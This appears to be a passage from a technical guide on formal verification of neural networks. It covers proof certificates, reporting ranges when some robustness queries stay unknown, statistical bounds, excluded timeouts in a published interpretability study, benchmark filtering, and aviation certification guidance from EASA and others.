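For a solver like β-CROWN, the certificate would contain the splits, the slopes α and the multipliers β. Any permitted values of α and β give a correct bound, so the checker would compute one bound per final case without repeating the search or the gradient steps. It would also have to verify the intermediate bounds, because one wrong bound on a hidden neuron can invalidate every bound computed from it.

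Certificates can become very large because they have to account for every final case, and α,β-CROWN needed more than seven million subproblems for the ACAS Xu benchmark. Arithmetic with exact fractions is also much slower than GPU arithmetic. Kaulen and colleagues describe mandatory proofs for "unsat" verdicts as a longer-term goal for the competition, so users can't yet expect every solver to supply them. For now, it may be sensible to reserve proofs for the few queries on which a safety argument depends.

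A checker would catch bugs in the search, the pruning and the solver's arithmetic, including errors that two solvers share, but it would not catch a query that encodes the wrong property. A correct proof about real numbers would also not reveal that a network was built to fail at 32-bit precision, because the property does hold when the network is computed with real numbers.

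## Reporting a mixed result

A run over many test points usually ends with some queries proved, some refuted and some unknown. Because of the unknown queries, the results support only a range for the share of test points around which the network is robust, though readers tend to want a single number.

In an invented example, a team runs one robustness query on an image classifier for each of 1,000 test images. An attack refutes 250 queries, fast bounds prove 500, and a complete solver proves another 100 within its time limit. That leaves 150 unknown. For 120 of these, the team also draws 9,000 inputs per query uniformly at random from the input set, and none violates the property.

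| Outcome | Images | Is the network robust there? |
|---|---|---|
| Proved | 600 | Yes |
| Refuted | 250 | No |
| Unknown, with a statistical bound | 120 | Not known |
| Unknown, without one | 30 | Not known |

### The range that the counts support

If the property fails for every unknown query, the network is robust on 600 of the 1,000 images. If it holds for all of them, the number is 750. In general, for N queries,

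proved/N ≤ robust share ≤ (N − refuted)/N,

so the robust share of this sample lies between 60% and 75%.

The common shortcut of dropping the unknown queries and reporting 600/850, or 70.6%, is right only if the property holds for about 106 of the 150 unknown queries, the same proportion as among the decided ones. Nothing in the run supports this assumption, because no stage settled the unknown queries, and the property may hold more or less often among them than among the rest. At Airbus, the property held at every point that the attack and CROWN left open. If the same were true here, the robust share would be 75%. In SoundnessBench, where the counterexamples are hidden from attacks, the property always fails, and the same result here would make the share 60%.

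Dropping the unknowns can also reverse a comparison. Suppose a second network has 650 queries proved, 320 refuted and 30 unknown. Its robust share is between 65% and 68%. Dropping the unknowns gives 67.0%, which is lower than the first network's 70.6%, but the first network's true share could be anywhere from ten percentage points higher than the second's to eight points lower.

### Where a statistical bound belongs

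The 120 images with a statistical bound stay in the unknown group. Counting them as robust would wrongly raise the lower end of the range from 60% to 72%.

The bounds on violation probability need a separate figure because they apply to random disturbances. If 9,000 random samples per image include no violations, we can say with 95% confidence that the violation probability is at most 0.1% for every image, for up to 400 images at once. These images are not necessarily safer than the refuted ones, since a refuted query may have a violation probability far below 0.1%, as the two-neuron network does with t = 1.999.

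A fair figure for random disturbances therefore needs samples around the refuted images too. Suppose these give upper limits that average 1%. The proved images contribute nothing, and the 30 images without samples could fail every time, so the average violation probability over the 1,000 images is at most

(600 × 0 + 250 × 0.01 + 120 × 0.001 + 30 × 1)/1,000 = 3.3%.

Nearly all of this limit comes from the 30 images without samples. If 9,000 samples for each of them also showed no failures, the limit would fall to about 0.27%. This sampling would take little compute and would not change the 60% to 75% range for robustness.

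### From the test images to the population

The range so far describes 1,000 particular images. A claim about the population they come from has to allow for sampling error as well. Hoeffding's inequality covers this: the share of n independent draws that have some property lies within

e = √(ln(2/δ)/(2n))

of the population's share, with probability at least 1 − δ. For n = 1,000 and δ = 0.05, e is 0.043. The sample's robust share is somewhere between 60% and 75%, and the population's share is within 4.3 points of it, so at 95% confidence the population's share lies between 55.7% and 79.3%. The exact binomial limits are a little tighter, at about 56.9% and 77.7%.

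Applying the same inequality to the 850 decided queries would give an interval of 65.9% to 75.2%. This interval looks more precise, but its lower end is ten percentage points higher than the evidence supports.

The range from 55.7% to 79.3% is 23.6 points wide, of which 15 come from unknown queries and 8.6 from sampling error. Ten times as many test images would cut the sampling error to 2.7 points but leave the other 15 roughly unchanged, narrowing the range to about 17.7 points. Settling half of the unknown queries would narrow it to 16.1 points with no new images. The larger test set would also add some 1,350 queries that run to the solver's time limit, so here the extra solver time is probably better used on the original unknowns.

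Hoeffding's inequality assumes independent draws from the population that the claim is about. A thousand frames from a few videos aren't independent, because neighbouring frames are nearly identical. The result also depends on which images are chosen, and many studies query only those that the network classifies correctly. If the 1,000 images in the example were the correctly classified part of a test set of 1,100, the proved share would be 60% of the queried images but 54.5% of the whole set, and it is easy to report both percentages under the same name.

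### Excluded timeouts in a published experiment

The experiments in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* show when leaving out timeouts is harmless and when it isn't. The paper is about circuits, which are parts of a network that reproduce its behaviour on some task. One experiment checks circuits that a conventional method found by testing sample inputs, with the rest of the network set to zero. It tests whether the circuit's output stays close to the full network's for every input in a small neighbourhood. A second experiment keeps the input fixed and lets the rest of the network take any values it could have for inputs in a neighbourhood.

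The solver had a limit of 45 seconds per query, or 120 seconds for the final checks on CIFAR-10 in the second experiment. The published percentages exclude batches of images on which a check timed out. The paper's appendix gives the number of batches and the timeout rates, so readers can calculate the possible range for all batches. The table gives these ranges for circuits found with the other components set to zero.

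| Experiment and data | Batches | Left out | Published robust share | Range over all batches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs vary: MNIST digits | 100 | 1 | 19.2% | 19–20% |
| Inputs vary: CIFAR-10 | 100 | 1 | 46.5% | 46–47% |
| Inputs vary: traffic signs | 129 | 2 | 27.6% | 27–29% |
| Inputs vary: aircraft taxiing | 100 | 5 | 9.5% | 9–14% |
| Other components vary: MNIST digits | 100 | 12 | 58.0% | 51–63% |
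| Other components vary: CIFAR-10 | 100 | 31 | 46.4% | 32–63% |
| Other components vary: traffic signs | 129 | 8 | 38.0% | 36–42% |
| Other components vary: aircraft taxiing | 100 | 2 | 57.1% | 56–58% |

The exclusions hardly matter in the first experiment. Even on the taxiing images, where 5% of the checks timed out, the share can't exceed 14%.

On CIFAR-10 in the second experiment, the published 46.4% corresponds to 32 of 69 batches, and the other 31 could move it a long way. The paper attaches a standard error of 6 points, which reflects the number of batches it kept and takes no account of the ones it left out. The main conclusion survives, because the paper's own method produces circuits with a proof in every case, and the conventional circuits fail on at least 37 of the 100 batches. A finer comparison does not. Setting the other components to their average values instead of zero gives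 33.3%, or 23 of 69, with a range of 23% to 54%. The two ranges overlap so much that the data can't rank the two conventional methods. (The paper left out a batch if either method's check timed out, so the complete records might narrow both ranges.)

If an attack settles most of the false queries early, the timeouts may contain a higher proportion of true properties than the rest of the set. The published percentages for the conventional circuits would then be too low, making the new method look better by comparison. Printing the number of unknowns next to each percentage would easily have avoided this question.

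### Benchmarks without the easy queries

A pipeline's success rate also depends on which queries the benchmark includes. In the invented run, the pipeline decides 850 of 1,000 queries, or 85%. If a benchmark designer first removed every query that an attack refutes or fast bounds prove, 250 hard queries would remain. The solver would prove 100 of them, so the same pipeline would have a success rate of 40% on the same network.

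The designers of the competition's vision transformer benchmark filtered it in this way, removing cases that attacks or simple proofs could settle. α,β-CROWN proved 61% of the remaining cases, which is almost certainly lower than the share it could decide on ordinary images with the same two networks. Because of the filtering, we can also infer very little from this result about how robust these transformers are.

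Filtering is reasonable for comparing complete solvers, since easy queries would only add the same verdicts to every tool's total. It is much less suitable for designing a pipeline. The attack and the fast bounds together settle three quarters of the original 1,000 queries but none of the 250 hard ones, so applying the cost model to the hard queries alone would favor leaving both out.

Readers can undo the distortion if the designer publishes how many queries each filter removed. Adding the 250 refuted and 500 proved queries back to the solver's 100 gives 850 of 1,000 again. Without those counts, readers can't use the success rate on a filtered benchmark to predict the rate on unfiltered queries. Filtering can also raise the rate, for example if the designer drops queries that no known tool can solve.

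### What aviation authorities have published

In aviation, a mixed result eventually goes to a certification authority. Since 2020, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has been working out what evidence to ask for when a product contains machine learning. Most of its publications so far are research or guidance, and its first general rules are still a proposal.

*Formal Methods use for Learning Assurance* (ForMuLA, 2023), by EASA and Collins Aerospace, deals most directly with proofs. Formal methods are mathematical techniques for proving that a system has a stated property. The project applied them to a deep-learning model that estimates the remaining useful life of mechanical bearings in airborne equipment. Maintenance staff use the estimates on the ground, so a wrong estimate does not directly affect the control of an aircraft.

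According to EASA, one of the project's aims was to identify formal methods that could serve as "means of compliance", which are ways for an applicant to show that a product meets a certification objective. The project examined the model's stability, its robustness and whether it behaves as intended. In an invented example for a bearing, intended behaviour might include a rule that more wear never raises the estimated life. The project also covered data quality, and statistical techniques had a supporting role. ForMuLA recommends no particular method or tool and concludes that formal methods need to scale better before they can handle models with many inputs.

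ForMuLA contributed to MLEAP, a larger project that Airbus Protect, the French metrology laboratory LNE and the software company Numalis carried out for the agency. The MLEAP Consortium's *Machine Learning Application Approval* (2024) deals with the completeness of data, performance on unseen data, and robustness. Its three test cases were the transcription of air traffic control speech, the detection of damage in photographs of aircraft, and ACAS Xu. The consortium notes that "robustness" in EASA's guidance covers adversarial inputs, unusual operating conditions, outliers and inputs unlike the training data, and that other standards define the word differently. A proof for small pixel changes covers only part of that list, so an applicant who reports "75% robust" without stating the exact property may be misunderstood.

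The MLEAP report includes a disclaimer that it does not commit EASA to anything, but EASA (2024) expects the findings to support its rulemaking. It has already used early results in the second issue of its AI concept paper, the guidance document that sets out objectives for applicants.

Guidance can still become binding in an individual case. EASA reports that it already applies its first two concept papers to certification projects through special conditions. A special condition is a requirement that an authority writes for a particular product when the existing rules don't cover one of its features, and the applicant must meet it. The UK's Civil Aviation Authority (CAA) has done the same because, according to its *Trustworthiness of machine learning based systems*, the current specifications for small aeroplanes are not adequate for machine learning.

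General rules are further off. In November 2025, EASA responded to the EU's AI Act with a Notice of Proposed Amendment, NPA 2025-07. It contains what the agency calls detailed specifications on AI trustworthiness, which, unlike the Act, are not binding. Public comments closed in March 2026, and the agency had yet to respond to them in September, according to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*. A second proposal is meant to adapt the general framework to individual areas of aviation. A draft third issue of the concept paper, published in June 2026 and open for comment until 12 August, extends the guidance to reinforcement learning and to advanced automation, which can operate without a human user present (EASA, 2026).

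Industry is writing its own standard for developing and assuring aeronautical systems that use machine learning, through a joint committee of two standards bodies, SAE International and EUROCAE. The draft is called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited comments on it in August 2025. Slides from SAE G-34/EUROCAE WG-114 (2025) that month gave a publication target of June 2026, while EUROCAE's *WG-114* page has given 31 December 2026. Such a standard is not law, but an authority may accept it as a way to show compliance.

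EASA (2026), a paper the agency presented to other aviation authorities in September 2026, proposes that an AI-based tool may need no formal qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its outputs. It also proposes that a tool whose output people rely on without such a check should be qualified to a level that matches the risk. A verifier is ordinary software, not an AI-based tool, but by the same reasoning a "proved" verdict without a certificate calls for much more evidence about the solver than a replayed counterexample does.

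The same paper encourages early, non-binding technical talks between authorities and applicants. An applicant could use these talks to agree with the authority, before the run, on how unknown queries will count.

### What a reviewer needs

A reviewer should be able to recompute every percentage and repeat any query, so a report should give the exact version of each tool as well as its name. The 2025 competition report by Kaulen and colleagues identifies the exact version of the code for several tools, and α,β-CROWN's team keeps its competition version separate from the one it recommends for other uses. A report should also state the hardware, since competition teams could choose between a machine with 64 virtual processors and no GPU and smaller ones with a GPU, all at similar cost. The competition also made teams fix their settings before it released the final queries. A reviewer of any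 other run should ask whether the settings were fixed beforehand there too, because tuning on the reported queries makes a pipeline look better than it will be on new ones.

The table lists what to record, with entries for the invented run.

| Item | Entry in the invented run |
|---|---|
| Exact property | The correct label keeps the highest score when each pixel changes by at most 0.01, on a scale from 0 to 1 |
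| Network | The model file, with a checksum and its numeric precision |
| Test points | 1,000 images drawn at random from the correctly classified part of the test set; no other filter |
| Input set and distribution | For proofs, the full box around each image; for statistical bounds, a uniform distribution over that box |
| Stage that gave each verdict | Attack: 250 refuted. Fast bounds: 500 proved. Complete solver: 100 proved |
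| Limits | 10 attack restarts of 100 steps; 300 seconds of solver time per query; no early stopping |
| Tool versions | The code version, settings file and random seed for each stage |
| Hardware | GPU model and memory, number of processor cores, and number of queries running at once |
| Counterexamples | All 250 inputs at full precision, with the result of replaying each one on the deployed system |
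| Unknowns | 146 reached the time limit and 4 ran out of memory; all 150 stay in the total, which gives a robust share of 60% to 75% |
| Statistical bounds | 120 of the unknowns: 9,000 clean samples each, violation probability at most 0.1%, all limits holding at once with 95% confidence |
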